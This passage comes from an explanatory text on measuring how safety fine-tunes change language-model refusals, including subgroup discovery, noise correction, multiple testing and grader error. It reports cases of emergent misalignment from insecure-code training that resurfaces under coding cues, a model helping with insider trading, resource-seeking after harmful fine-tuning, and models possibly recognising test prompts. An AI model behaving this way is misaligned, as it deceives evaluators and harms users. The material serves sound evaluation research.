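The second intervention, further training on good examples after the bad ones, had the same weakness. After 10,000 good examples, models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained coding cues. The third, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable in that setting. This removed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but similar statements in a prompt could bring it back, even ones with the opposite meaning. All three interventions probably still help, since Dubiński and colleagues found that they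 often reduce misbehaviour even when a cue is present, but testing only on prompts without cues would greatly overstate their effect.

Dubiński and colleagues also plotted results for single questions, which is close to an ICE plot with the share of insecure code in the training data on the horizontal axis. Averaged over the eight questions, misaligned answers under the coding instruction rose steadily with that share, but some questions showed a different pattern. When the user offered to grant the model one wish, for example, misalignment fell over part of the range as the share grew. The researchers trained extra models at three of the shares to check this pattern, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. For such questions, diluting the bad data a little more could increase misalignment.

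A safety fine-tune can also weaken refusals outside the area it covers. *PsychoSafe* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to refuse in a way informed by psychology and compared the fine-tuned model with the original.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that its fine-tuned model refused 17.0% of 200 unsafe prompts written to resemble safe ones, compared with 59.0% for the original model. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer of the safe prompts. It did well on prompts like those it was trained on, and it probably refused less often here because it treated these prompts as outside its scope. Some of its answers to the unsafe prompts may have been harmless, but a 42-point fall is still a large effect in the wrong direction, and a test restricted to the fine-tune's own area would have missed it.

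### Published prompts and their rewordings

Developers often test safety with public prompts, which a model may have seen word for word in training. Some models do respond differently to these prompts. A Llama 3 model helped with insider trading in more than 85% of runs on a widely circulated test prompt, but in about 1% of runs on a much shorter version of the same scenario. Rewordings of about the original length also drew more violations than the short version, so the cause may be length or structure rather than the exact words.

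Harmful prompts are harder to reword than harmless ones because a language model may refuse to write the new versions. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) instead uses machine translation to turn each prompt into a language such as Japanese or Finnish and back into English. It looks for a result that differs noticeably from the original without drifting too far, and separately checks whether the intent survived. Every model then receives the same rewordings, so the paper compares prompts while holding the models fixed. It concludes that testing a single standard wording understates how much safety results depend on phrasing.

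The size of the difference depends on the test. Neuwinger and colleagues gave seven fixed models two paraphrases of each prompt template. The paraphrases drew unsafe answers more often from all seven models on one set of prompts, by up to 3.7 points, but not on another. The second set consists of short, direct requests, which a paraphrase mostly restates, while prompts in the first set often rely on an elaborate framing that a paraphrase can alter. The terms that fill a template also matter. Templates that drew unsafe answers from a model with some terms but not others accounted for 60–100% of all unsafe answers, so testing only one version of each template would have missed about half of the vulnerable ones.

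Rewording a harmless prompt can also change whether a model refuses it. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) presents about 10,000 harmless prompts, grouped into clusters of close rewordings to detect when a model accepts one phrasing and refuses another. The set includes only prompts that received middling scores from automatic safety classifiers, so it probably produces more inconsistency than everyday questions would.

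A gap between a model's results on published and reworded prompts doesn't prove that it has memorised the test. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models sometimes answer a benchmark question correctly and fail on a paraphrase, but in many other cases do the reverse. Ordinary sensitivity to wording could explain both patterns, while memorising the original could explain only the first.

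An effect curve could help separate the two explanations for a safety fine-tune. The evaluator would put the published wording and a dozen rewordings on the horizontal axis and measure refusals before and after the fine-tune. If the fine-tune had mainly taught the model to recognise the test, the curves for most requests would be high at the published wording and lower at the rewordings. If the model were merely sensitive to phrasing, the high and low points would fall at different wordings for different requests.

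## How can groups be found among hundreds of curves?

Colouring the curves by a feature reveals a group only if the evaluator thinks of the right feature. With 200 curves and dozens of recorded features, letting a program search is easier. The program can cluster curves of similar shape and then look for a feature that each cluster's members share. Or it can split the curves by each feature in turn and check how similar the curves within each group are.

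### Clustering by shape

Britton's VINE starts by clustering the curves. Each curve begins as its own cluster, and VINE repeatedly merges the most similar clusters until a chosen number remains. It compares the curves' slopes, so two curves with the same shape at different heights count as alike. Britton also tried comparing heights, but the resulting groups were visibly wrong.

VINE then describes each cluster by fitting a decision tree with a single split, which finds the yes/no question that best separates the cluster from all the other cases. For prompts, the question might be whether the text is longer than 50 words. VINE merges clusters that have nearly the same question and answer. It then draws one average curve per cluster, with thicker lines for larger clusters. When the feature on the axis has only two values, VINE draws bars instead, so a plot of an intervention that is off or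 on would have one bar per cluster.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, object to several parts of this procedure. The user has to choose the number of clusters, which is hard to do well. VINE also describes each cluster separately, so the descriptions can overlap. If one cluster's rule is "longer than 50 words" and another's is "in French", a long French prompt fits both. And VINE doesn't measure how strong an interaction is. On simulated data, VINE grouped the curves sensibly when set to two clusters. When set to five, it merged them into three, two of which still mixed curves with clearly different shapes.

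### Splitting by feature

REPID (short for "regional effect plots with implicit interaction detection") considers only groups that a recorded feature can describe. It first centres each curve by subtracting the curve's own average over the m points on the axis:

f^c(x_k, c_i) = f(x_k, c_i) − (1/m) Σ_k f(x_k, c_i).

This differs from centring at a reference value, because the curves no longer all meet at one point. REPID then measures how much the curves in a group differ by adding up their squared distances from the group's average curve f̄^c:

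R(group) = Σ_k Σ_i [f^c(x_k, c_i) − f̄^c(x_k)]².

Herbinger and colleagues call this quantity the risk. They prove that it depends only on interactions between x and the other features. If it is zero, all the curves in the group have the same shape.

REPID tries splitting the cases into two groups at every possible threshold of every feature except the plotted one, and keeps the split with the smallest total risk. It then repeats the search inside each group, which produces a decision tree. The user can limit the tree's depth, set a minimum group size, or require each split to achieve at least a set fraction of the previous split's improvement.

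The reduction in risk also measures the strength of an interaction. For a split of a parent group into a left and a right group, the interaction importance is

[R(parent) − R(left) − R(right)] / R(all cases).

A feature's importance is the sum of this quantity over all the splits that use it. The importances of all the features add up to the share of the variation between curves that the groups account for.

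Herbinger and colleagues demonstrate the method on 500 cases simulated from

Y = 0.2X₁ − 8X₂ + 8X₂·1[X₁ > 0] + 16X₂·1[X₃ = 0] + noise,

with three further features that have no effect. The slope for X₂ can be −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on X₁ and X₃. They fitted a random forest and applied REPID to its curves for X₂. The first split was on X₃, with an importance of 0.835. Both of the resulting groups then split on X₁, which had a total importance of 0.14. Together the splits removed 97.5% of the variation between curves, and none of them used an irrelevant feature. In the formula itself, X₃ accounts for 80% of the variance in slopes and X₁ for 20%, so the result is close to the truth, although it understates the weaker interaction somewhat.

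Real data rarely divide so cleanly. In a model of survival on the Titanic, fitted to 891 passengers, the average predicted chance of survival falls with age until about 20 and then levels off. In REPID's groups, the fall is steep for men in the middle and lower classes, while predicted survival is high at every age for women who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare. Sex accounted for 28% of the variation between curves, class for 17%, fare for 13% and port of embarkation for 6%, which leaves 36% inside the final groups.

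Because REPID chooses one split at a time, it can miss groups that are defined only by two features together. Suppose an intervention raises the refusal rate by 20 points for long English prompts and short French ones, and lowers it by 20 points for short English prompts and long French ones. If the four kinds of prompt are equally common, splitting by length alone or by language alone doesn't reduce the variation, so the search may stop before it finds the groups. Decision trees can also change a lot when the data change slightly. The importance scores were stable in the simulations that Herbinger and colleagues repeated 30 times, but an evaluator should still check whether the same groups appear in a different sample of prompts.

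### Later tools

REPID finds a separate set of groups for each plotted feature. Prompts might divide by topic in a plot of severity and by language in a plot of length, which makes the plots hard to read together. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, introduced GADGET, which finds one set of groups for all the plots. It adds up the risks for the plotted features and chooses the split that most reduces the total. REPID is the special case with a single plotted feature. GADGET also works with other kinds of effect plot, including one designed for correlated features, and includes a test for spurious interactions.

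*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python package that automates much of this work. The paper's example is a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The average curve for hour of day hides the difference between working days, which have two commuting peaks, and other days, which have a single leisure peak. The package also estimates how much of the variance in the model's predictions the plots explain, which is 70.3% with one average curve per feature and 90.2% with separate curves for the groups.

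Effector rejects splits that repeat an earlier finding. Once it has split the hour curves by working day, splitting the working-day curves by hour adds nothing, because both splits describe the same interaction. Similarly, if an evaluator finds that the effect of severity depends on topic, the fact that the effect of topic depends on severity is not a separate finding.

Finding the groups is fast once the curves are stored. With 10,000 cases and five features, Effector took a millisecond or two and made no further calls to the model. A language-model evaluator could likewise collect the answers once and search them as often as needed. But Effector requires a table of features and a model that makes predictions from it, whereas varying a prompt means rewriting text. The evaluator would have to collect the curves separately and then apply the splitting step to them.

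### When the axis is the intervention

With the intervention on the axis, each curve has only two points, the refusal rates at z = 0 and z = 1. Let d_i be the difference between them, which is the effect on prompt i. The average of the two points lies halfway between them, so the centred curve has the values

−d_i/2 at z = 0 and +d_i/2 at z = 1.

The group's average curve has the values −d̄/2 and +d̄/2, where d̄ is the mean effect in the group. At each point, the squared distance between the two curves is (d_i − d̄)²/4. Adding the two points and summing over the prompts gives

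R(group) = ½ Σ_i (d_i − d̄)².

The factor of one half doesn't affect which split is best. REPID therefore becomes an ordinary regression tree that predicts the effect on each prompt from the prompt's features. Any standard statistics package can fit one. In the earlier example with 500 direct requests (+20 points) and 500 requests framed as fiction (−20), the risk is ½ × 1,000 × 20² = 200,000, and splitting by framing reduces it to zero.

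Medical researchers never observe d_i, so *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) develops a "causal tree" that estimates each group's effect by comparing its treated and untreated members. An evaluator with paired runs doesn't need this method.

### When the axis is a prompt feature

The same procedure works on effect curves. In the invented severity example, the fine-tune adds refusals mainly to dangerous requests in group A (computer security) and mainly to harmless questions in group B (medicines). Subtracting each group's average over the five levels (+16 points in A and +18 in B) gives the centred curves.

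| Centred effect (points) | Benign | Low | Moderate | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | −16 | −16 | −6 | +14 | +24 |
| Group B | +12 | +12 | +2 | −8 | −18 |
| Average of A and B | −2 | −2 | −2 | +3 | +3 |
| Distance of either group from the average | 14 | 14 | 4 | 11 | 21 |

Suppose every prompt follows its group's curve exactly. Before the split, each curve adds 14² + 14² + 4² + 11² + 21² = 970 to the risk, for a total of 194,000 across the 200 curves. Splitting by topic puts identical curves together, which removes all the variation within each group and reduces the risk to zero.

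Now suppose nobody recorded the topic, but the evaluator did record whether each prompt mentions a quantity. This is true of 80% of the medicine prompts and 20% of the security prompts. Each half of the split then contains 80 prompts from one group and 20 from the other. The squared distance between the two groups' curves, added over the five levels, is 4 × 970 = 3,880. In a mixture with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the average squared distance from the mixture's own mean is

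0.8 × 0.2 × 3,880 = 620.8,

compared with 0.5 × 0.5 × 3,880 = 970 before the split. The risk falls from 194,000 to 124,160, so the split removes 36% of the variation. In general, a label that matches the true group for a share q of the prompts in each group removes (2q − 1)². A label that is right 90% of the time removes only 64%.

An imperfect label also makes the groups look more alike than they are. On harmless questions, the average effect is +24 points for prompts that mention a quantity and +6 for the rest, while the true effects are +30 for prompts about medicines and zero for prompts about security. The evaluator would still notice the over-refusal but underestimate it, and would probably attribute it to the mention of a quantity instead of the topic.

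Sampling noise lowers these percentages further. With 20 answers per condition, it adds about 530 to each curve's expected contribution to the risk, and no split on prompt features can remove that amount. Splitting on the true topic would then remove about 65% of the variation instead of 100%, and splitting on the imperfect label would remove about 23% instead of 36%.

Centring has a cost as well. Suppose a fine-tune adds 5 points at every level of severity for one topic and 35 points at every level for another. All the centred curves are flat and identical, so REPID finds no groups, although the difference matters a great deal to users. The variation between uncentred curves splits exactly into two parts:

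total = R + m Σ_i (ē_i − ē)²,

where ē_i is the average height of effect curve i and ē is the mean of those heights. In the severity example, the second part is only 5 × 200 × 1² = 1,000, compared with 194,000 for the first. With the flat curves, all the variation is in the second part. An evaluator should therefore fit two trees, one to the centred curves and one to their average heights.

### Tables and regression

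If the evaluator has a few groups in mind before seeing the results, such as the languages a product supports, a subgroup table is simpler than any of these methods and easier to check. The table becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Five features with four values each make 1,024 cells, far more than 200 prompts can fill.

A regression can include several features and estimate how much the intervention's effect changes with each. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) fits one to refusals on 20 test items. The interaction between using an instruction-tuned model and framing the prompt as an evaluation was +0.67 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.94. This means the factor by which the framing changed the odds of refusal was about 1.9 times as large for the instruction-tuned model. A reader couldn't get an estimate this precise from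 a plot. But the regression gives every item its own starting level and assumes the same interaction for all of them, so it can't show whether the framing matters for some items and not for others.

Regression can also detect only the interactions that the analyst includes. In the severity example, the two topics' opposite trends nearly cancel, so a regression in percentage points that let the effect vary with topic and with severity separately would show almost nothing. The regression needs a term that combines intervention, topic and severity. Ten recorded features form 45 pairs, and an analyst is unlikely to specify the right one without a tree or a plot as a guide.

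Regression can also handle data with several layers. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) treats answers as nested within prompts and prompts within larger groups. It uses partial pooling, in which the estimate for each prompt also draws on data from the others. This helps most when each prompt has few answers. The same method can stop sampling prompts on which the model behaves consistently and use the remaining sampling budget on the uncertain ones.

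### Honest splitting and causal forests

A tree searches many possible splits and keeps the one that looks best, but which one looks best depends partly on luck. Athey and Imbens explain that the search tends to put cases with extreme values in the same group, so the group's average is more extreme than it would be in new data. Their remedy is honest splitting, which uses half the data to find the groups and the other half to estimate the effect in each. In their simulations, 90% confidence intervals from causal trees contained the true effect only 80–85% of the time when the same data served both purposes, compared with 89–90% with honest splitting. However, honest splitting leaves less data for each step, and trees that used all the data for both had mean squared errors 7–24% lower.

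With 200 base prompts, an evaluator could search for groups among 100 of them, write down the rules that define those groups, and measure the effects on the other 100. All versions of a base prompt should stay in the same half. Sampling new answers to the original prompts is a weaker check, because it accounts for chance in the answers but not in which prompts the test set contains.

Causal forests extend honest splitting to many trees. In *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015), Wager and Athey call a tree honest if it uses each case's outcome either to place the splits or to estimate the effects, but not both. Each tree uses a different random part of the data, as in an ordinary random forest, so a case that helps place the splits in one tree can help estimate effects in another. This way, the forest as a whole doesn't waste half the data.

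A causal forest predicts an effect for every case, including new ones, but it doesn't produce readable groups. It is better for predicting how an intervention will affect a new prompt, while a single tree is better for showing developers which kind of prompt to fix. With paired runs, an ordinary random forest fitted to the differences d_i can replace the causal forest. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) combines prediction with readable groups for clinical trials. It uses black-box models to help build one readable tree, then estimates each group's effect from data not used to build that tree.

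Honest splitting can make predictions of individual effects less accurate. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, compared forests with and without it on 7,500 benchmark datasets. It worked reasonably well when differences between individuals were small or hard to detect. When the differences were large, honest forests sometimes needed 27% more data to predict individual effects equally well. Evaluators might therefore consider omitting it when prediction is their only goal, but to report the size of an effect in a newly found group, they still need data that weren't used to find that group.

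Honest splitting also doesn't prevent very small groups. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) shows that even when the true effect is the same for everyone, a tree often splits off a handful of cases at the edge of a feature's range. The average in such a group can be far from the true effect, even though the tree is accurate for most cases. Ordinary regression trees have a similar problem, so trees fitted to paired differences do too. A minimum group size of, say, 20 prompts reduces the risk but makes it impossible to isolate a smaller group that really behaves differently.

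### Groups that nobody has labelled

Tables, regressions, trees and forests can use only recorded features. If an intervention fails on sarcastic prompts and nobody has labelled sarcasm, no split can isolate those prompts. VINE can still put their curves in one cluster, but its one-question description will fit the cluster badly. The prompts in such a cluster are worth reading. If they seem to share a feature, the evaluator can label every prompt for it, without looking at the curves, and test it on the held-out half of the data.

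The remaining risk can also be a sign that a label is missing, because the evaluator can calculate how much variation sampling noise should produce. In the severity example with 20 answers per condition, splitting the curves by whether the prompt mentions a quantity leaves a risk of about 1,150 per curve. Noise explains only about 530 of that, so the prompts within each half must still differ in some way that the label doesn't capture.

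## How can real differences be told from chance and grading errors?

Even if an intervention had the same effect on every prompt, its estimated effect curves would differ between prompts, because each point comes from a limited number of sampled answers. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 50% of the time both with and without the intervention, and the evaluator samples 20 answers under each condition (z = 0 and z = 1). The estimated effect on that prompt has a standard error of about 16 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 31 points on either side. A centred effect is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 22 points.

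Among 200 prompts like this one, about 16 would appear to change by 30 points or more, even though the intervention affected none of them. A reader could probably find something those 16 prompts had in common.

### Subtracting the noise

The evaluator can calculate how much spread sampling alone should produce and subtract it from the spread in the data. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a formula for this. With N prompts and m answers per arm, it becomes

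variance of the true effects ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ (d_i − d̄)² − (1/N) Σᵢ [p₁ᵢ(1 − p₁ᵢ) + p₀ᵢ(1 − p₀ᵢ)] / (m − 1),

where p₁ᵢ and p₀ᵢ are the measured refusal rates for prompt i, d_i is the difference between them and d̄ is the average difference. The divisor is m − 1 because rates measured from a few answers make the noise look slightly smaller than it is.

Suppose the measured effects on 200 prompts have a standard deviation of 20 points, and sampling noise alone would produce one of 15.8. Subtracting the noise variance of 250 from the total variance of 400 leaves 150 for real differences, which is a standard deviation of about 12 points. With 200 prompts, the total variance is uncertain by about plus or minus 80, so the true standard deviation probably lies between 8 and 15 points. If the measured effects had a standard deviation of only 16 points, almost nothing would remain after the subtraction,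 and the evaluator would have no evidence that the effects differ between prompts. The subtraction can also give a negative number by chance, in which case the best estimate is zero.

Adding prompts doesn't reduce the noise in each prompt's estimate, so the subtraction is still needed. In a test on mathematics questions with five answers each, Wang found that the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

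We can use the same numbers to judge how far to trust a single curve. In the example, real differences make up 150/400, or 37.5%, of the variance. If the average effect is +10 points and one prompt shows +50, a reasonable estimate for that prompt is 10 + 0.375 × 40 = +25. Effects picked out because they are large usually shrink like this when measured again. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and first tested it on seven kinds of behaviour. One of the two that changed most was whether the model seeks more resources than its task needs. Good answers there fell by about 18 points at first, but by 12 points on newly written questions.

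### Testing many groups

Averaging over a group of prompts reduces the noise, but testing many groups makes false positives likely. If an intervention has the same effect everywhere and an evaluator runs 40 independent tests for differences at the 5% level, about two will be positive by chance. The probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Colouring a plot by 40 features and looking for a pattern carries much the same risk, even without calculating p-values.

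The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 groups, each p-value must be below 0.00125. In simulations in *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026), the chance of at least one false positive rose from 8.7% to 24.2% as the number of regions tested grew, but stayed between 3.8% and 6.0% with the correction. The drawback is that, with 40 groups, a group's difference must be about 3.2 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 2.

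The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among everything the evaluator reports. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to flag subgroups that a model treats differently:

1. Sort the p-values of all G groups from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/G.
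3. Report the k groups with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the five smallest of 40 p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.03, and the rest are much larger. The limits for the first five are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375, 0.005 and 0.00625, so the procedure reports four groups. Bonferroni would report only one. The looser rule suits a first search if the evaluator will check the findings on new prompts. Neither rule corrects the estimated size of an effect in a group that the search found, so honest splitting is still needed for that.

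Searches without such controls can produce mostly false findings. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) tested several ways of searching for a model's behaviours, and four of them had average false discovery rates between 51% and 67%.

When groups are small, a few answers can create a large gap. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) found that a content-moderation system flagged safe items about 8 points more often when their language was unknown than when it was English. The system had flagged 2 of 12 safe items in the unknown-language group and 4 of 46 in the English group. None of the six comparisons between language groups was statistically significant, even before correction for multiple comparisons.

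### Pairs, whole prompts and seeds

Both arms answer the same prompts, so the test should pair the results by prompt. With one answer per prompt in each arm, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose outcome changes. Suppose the outcome changes on 40 prompts, 30 from answered to refused and 10 from refused to answered. If the intervention made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. With many answers per prompt, the evaluator can analyse the differences d_i instead. For a coding test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the analysis is unpaired and uses one answer per question. Pairing the questions and averaging over many answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. These figures come from tests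 of correctness, and refusals may behave differently.

The evaluator can use the bootstrap to put an interval around an average effect. The evaluator draws 200 base prompts at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, recalculates the average effect, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must include a whole base prompt, with all its versions and answers. Kaplan wrote 30 questions with six paraphrases each and resampled the questions, because answers to paraphrases of one question tend to agree. If the correlation between paraphrases were 0.5, the 180 paraphrases would carry as much information as about 51 unrelated questions.

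Kaplan also checked the whole procedure by having every model answer every question twice and comparing the two sets of answers, so the true difference was zero. On the questions about seeking resources, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. An evaluator could do the same by sampling the original model twice and drawing "effect curves" from the two sets of answers, since any pattern in that plot is noise.

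When a test finds no effect, it helps to know how small an effect it could have detected. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard errors. For one prompt with 20 answers per arm, that is about 44 percentage points. For Kaplan's 35 harmful requests, with no paraphrases, the smallest average change detectable at that rate is 11 to 23 points.

All of these methods treat the fine-tuned model as fixed, but training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a starting number called the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on harmless data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved 150 versions. They tested each version on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73%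 or 82% of the requests depending only on the seed and on chance in its answers. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also varied, generally by more than repeated tests of the original. Fine-tuning on these datasets still made both models more harmful on average in every comparison, so the direction of the change was much more reliable than its size.

An evaluator needs several training runs with different random seeds to show that a training method makes models refuse more medical questions. A developer deciding whether to release a particular fine-tuned model only needs to know how that model behaves. With two runs, an evaluator could plot each prompt's effect in one against its effect in the other. Effects that reverse between runs are weak evidence about the method, however many answers the evaluator samples from each model.

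### The lineup test

These tests assess numbers that the evaluator has already chosen to calculate. To judge the plot itself, Goldstein and colleagues use a lineup, in which a viewer tries to find the real plot among simulated ones:

1. Fit a model of the form g(x) + h(c), which has no interaction between x and the other features. Keep its predictions and its errors.
2. Shuffle the errors among the cases and add them to the predictions. If the size of the errors varies between cases, leave each error with its own case and shuffle only the plus and minus signs. This gives a simulated dataset without an interaction.
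3. Fit the same kind of model that produced the real plot to the simulated data.
4. Draw its ICE plot. Any differences in shape between these curves must come from noise or from the fitting method.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 19 simulated plots, and put the real one among them at random.
6. Ask a viewer to pick the plot that looks different. A viewer who could only guess would be right 1 time in 20, so a correct choice gives a p-value of 0.05.

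In the depression trial, the real plot was easy to find, and Goldstein and colleagues thought it would stand out even among more than 20 plots. In the wine data, the real plot for pH was one of the two most extreme, but a viewer could easily have chosen the other one. Goldstein and colleagues call this modest evidence of an interaction, even though the coloured curves for strong and weak wines had looked quite different.

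The test works only if the viewer has not already seen the real plot. Its result also depends on the model in step 1, because a poor fit would make the simulated plots unrealistic.

### What would a test of equal effects need?

An evaluator of a language model has no fitted model to simulate from, but might shuffle the answers instead. For each version of each prompt, the evaluator would pool the 40 answers from the two arms, split them at random into two sets of 20, and draw effect curves from those sets. Repeating this would give 19 shuffled plots to put in a lineup with the real one.

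However, the shuffled plots show what the data would look like if the intervention had no effect on any prompt. If it raises the refusal rate by exactly 20 points on every prompt, the real curves will lie around +20 and the shuffled ones around zero, so anyone could pick out the real plot even though the effect doesn't vary across prompts. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) explains that tests of this kind are exact only for a hypothesis that fixes the effect on every unit, such as no effect on any unit.

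Shifting each plot to an average of zero doesn't fully solve this. If the refusal rate is 50% in one arm and 90% in the other, the effect estimated from the real data has a standard error of 13 points. Shuffling mixes the arms, so both have a rate of about 70% and the standard error rises to 14.5 points. The shuffled curves would therefore be more spread out than noise alone would make the real ones, which could hide a small difference between prompts.

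The hypothesis to test is that the effect is the same for every prompt, whatever its size:

f(x, c_i, 1) − f(x, c_i, 0) = τ for every i, for some unknown τ.

Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, developed such a test for experiments on people. If τ were known, they could subtract it from the treated people's outcomes and shuffle the treatment labels. But τ has to be estimated from the data, and treating the estimate as exact gave invalid results in some of their simulations. Instead, they run the test for every value of τ in a confidence interval, take the largest p-value, and add the probability that the interval misses the true τ. They applied this method to Head Start, a US preschool programme, and found that effects varied between children more than age, language background and earlier skills could explain.

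The subtraction doesn't work for refusals, since an answer is either a refusal or not, and subtracting 0.2 from it produces nothing that a model could do. An equal effect in points may also be impossible, because a refusal rate of 95% cannot rise by 20. Both problems disappear if the hypothesis is that the intervention multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor ψ for every prompt. Suppose 24 of the 40 answers to a prompt are refusals. Under this hypothesis, the chance of any particular division of those 24 between the two arms depends only on ψ, and not on how often the model tends to refuse that prompt. The evaluator can therefore:

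1. choose a value of ψ from a confidence interval for it,
2. simulate a division of the refusals for every prompt,
3. measure how much the simulated effects vary between prompts,
4. repeat this many times and count how often the simulated effects vary at least as much as the real ones, and
5. do the same for the other values of ψ, take the largest p-value and add the chance that the interval misses.

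When ψ = 1, the simulation is the same as shuffling the labels. Simulations with the best estimate of ψ would also give suitable plots for a lineup. A positive result means the effects differ in log-odds. Effects that are equal in log-odds can still differ in percentage points, so the evaluator has to choose the scale before running the test.

### Errors in grading

More answers reduce sampling noise, but they don't reduce a grader's systematic errors. Let θ be the true refusal rate, q₁ the share of refusals that the grader recognises and q₀ the share of other answers that it labels correctly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the measured rate as

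measured rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

If the grader is equally accurate in both arms, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (q₀ + q₁ − 1). With q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.95, a true effect of 40 points is measured as 34 points. A true effect of zero is still measured as zero, which is why Kaplan argues that comparing a model before and after a change largely avoids the problem of an imperfect grader.

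But a grader's accuracy can differ between groups of prompts. If the same grader recognises only 60% of refusals in another language, a 40-point effect there appears as 22 points, and an evaluator would see a false 12-point difference between the languages. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model labelled hate speech. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases with false alarms, was 0.959 for text about Christians but 0.754 for text about Asian people.

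The grader's accuracy can also differ between arms, especially if a fine-tune changes the style of the answers. Suppose the model refuses 50% of requests both before and after fine-tuning, but words its refusals less directly afterwards, so the grader recognises only 70% of them instead of 90%. The measured refusal rate then drops by 10 points, although the model refuses just as often. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety graders against 6,442 human labels and found that the graders substantially overstated how often attacks succeed. It warns that an attack that appears stronger may only be better at triggering the grader's mistakes.

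If q₀ and q₁ are known, solving the equation for θ gives a corrected rate:

θ = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using the same q₀ and q₁ for two models biases the comparison when the grader's accuracy differs between them. Estimating separate values for each arm avoids that bias but adds uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting each arm separately reduced a difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. To estimate a q₁ of about 0.90 to within 5 points, people have to label around 140 refusals. With four languages and two arms, they have to label about 1,100 refusals, plus the answers needed to estimate q₀.

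### A language gap checked by human readers

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested how closely a grader's measurement of an uneven safety change agrees with human judgement. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, using three seeds. As in Hawkins and colleagues' work, z = 1 stands for the harmless fine-tune.

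Nikkumbh and colleagues tested the model before and after the intervention on 291 families of harmful prompts. Each family is one request in English, Korean, Chinese and Swahili, so comparisons between languages are paired, as are comparisons between the model before and after the intervention. The model gave its most probable answer to each prompt, and the grader, Qwen3Guard, flagged answers as unsafe or controversial. They also ran about 250 harmless prompts in each language through the same grader.

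| Language | Flagged before, harmful prompts | Change, harmful prompts (points, 95% interval) | Change, harmless prompts (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 (−1.8 to +3.8) | +3.7 (+1.2 to +6.4) |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 (+8.9 to +16.7) | +5.5 (+2.1 to +9.1) |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 (+1.1 to +7.7) | +7.5 (+4.0 to +11.2) |
| Swahili | 6.2% | +0.3 (−2.6 to +3.2) | +2.5 (−1.5 to +6.4) |

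The share of Korean answers that were flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detected change in English. This alone does not show that the languages differ, because one of two similar-sized changes can be statistically significant while the other is not. Nikkumbh and colleagues therefore tested the difference directly, within each family. The Korean rise was 11.8 percentage points larger than the English one, with an interval from 6.8 to 16.7, and it was larger with every seed. They had registered the prediction of a larger Korean rise after seeing the result for one seed, so the other two seeds are a fair test of it. A version trained without any Korean examples showed about the same rise, so poor Korean training data was not the explanation.

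Native Korean speakers then read answers from one training run without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model. Three readers from outside the team also found rises, of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points, or about 40% to 75% of the grader's 14.1-point rise for the same run. One of the researchers had read some of the answers earlier and found no significant rise on Tiny Aya, where unsafe answers went from 5 to 11 on the larger set of 145 prompts (p = 0.07).

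The researcher's labels suggest why the grader exaggerates. Among the answers the researcher judged safe in one set, the grader passed 96 of 97 from the original model but 83 of 89 from the fine-tuned one. It wrongly flagged more safe answers from the fine-tuned model, so its errors did not cancel out.

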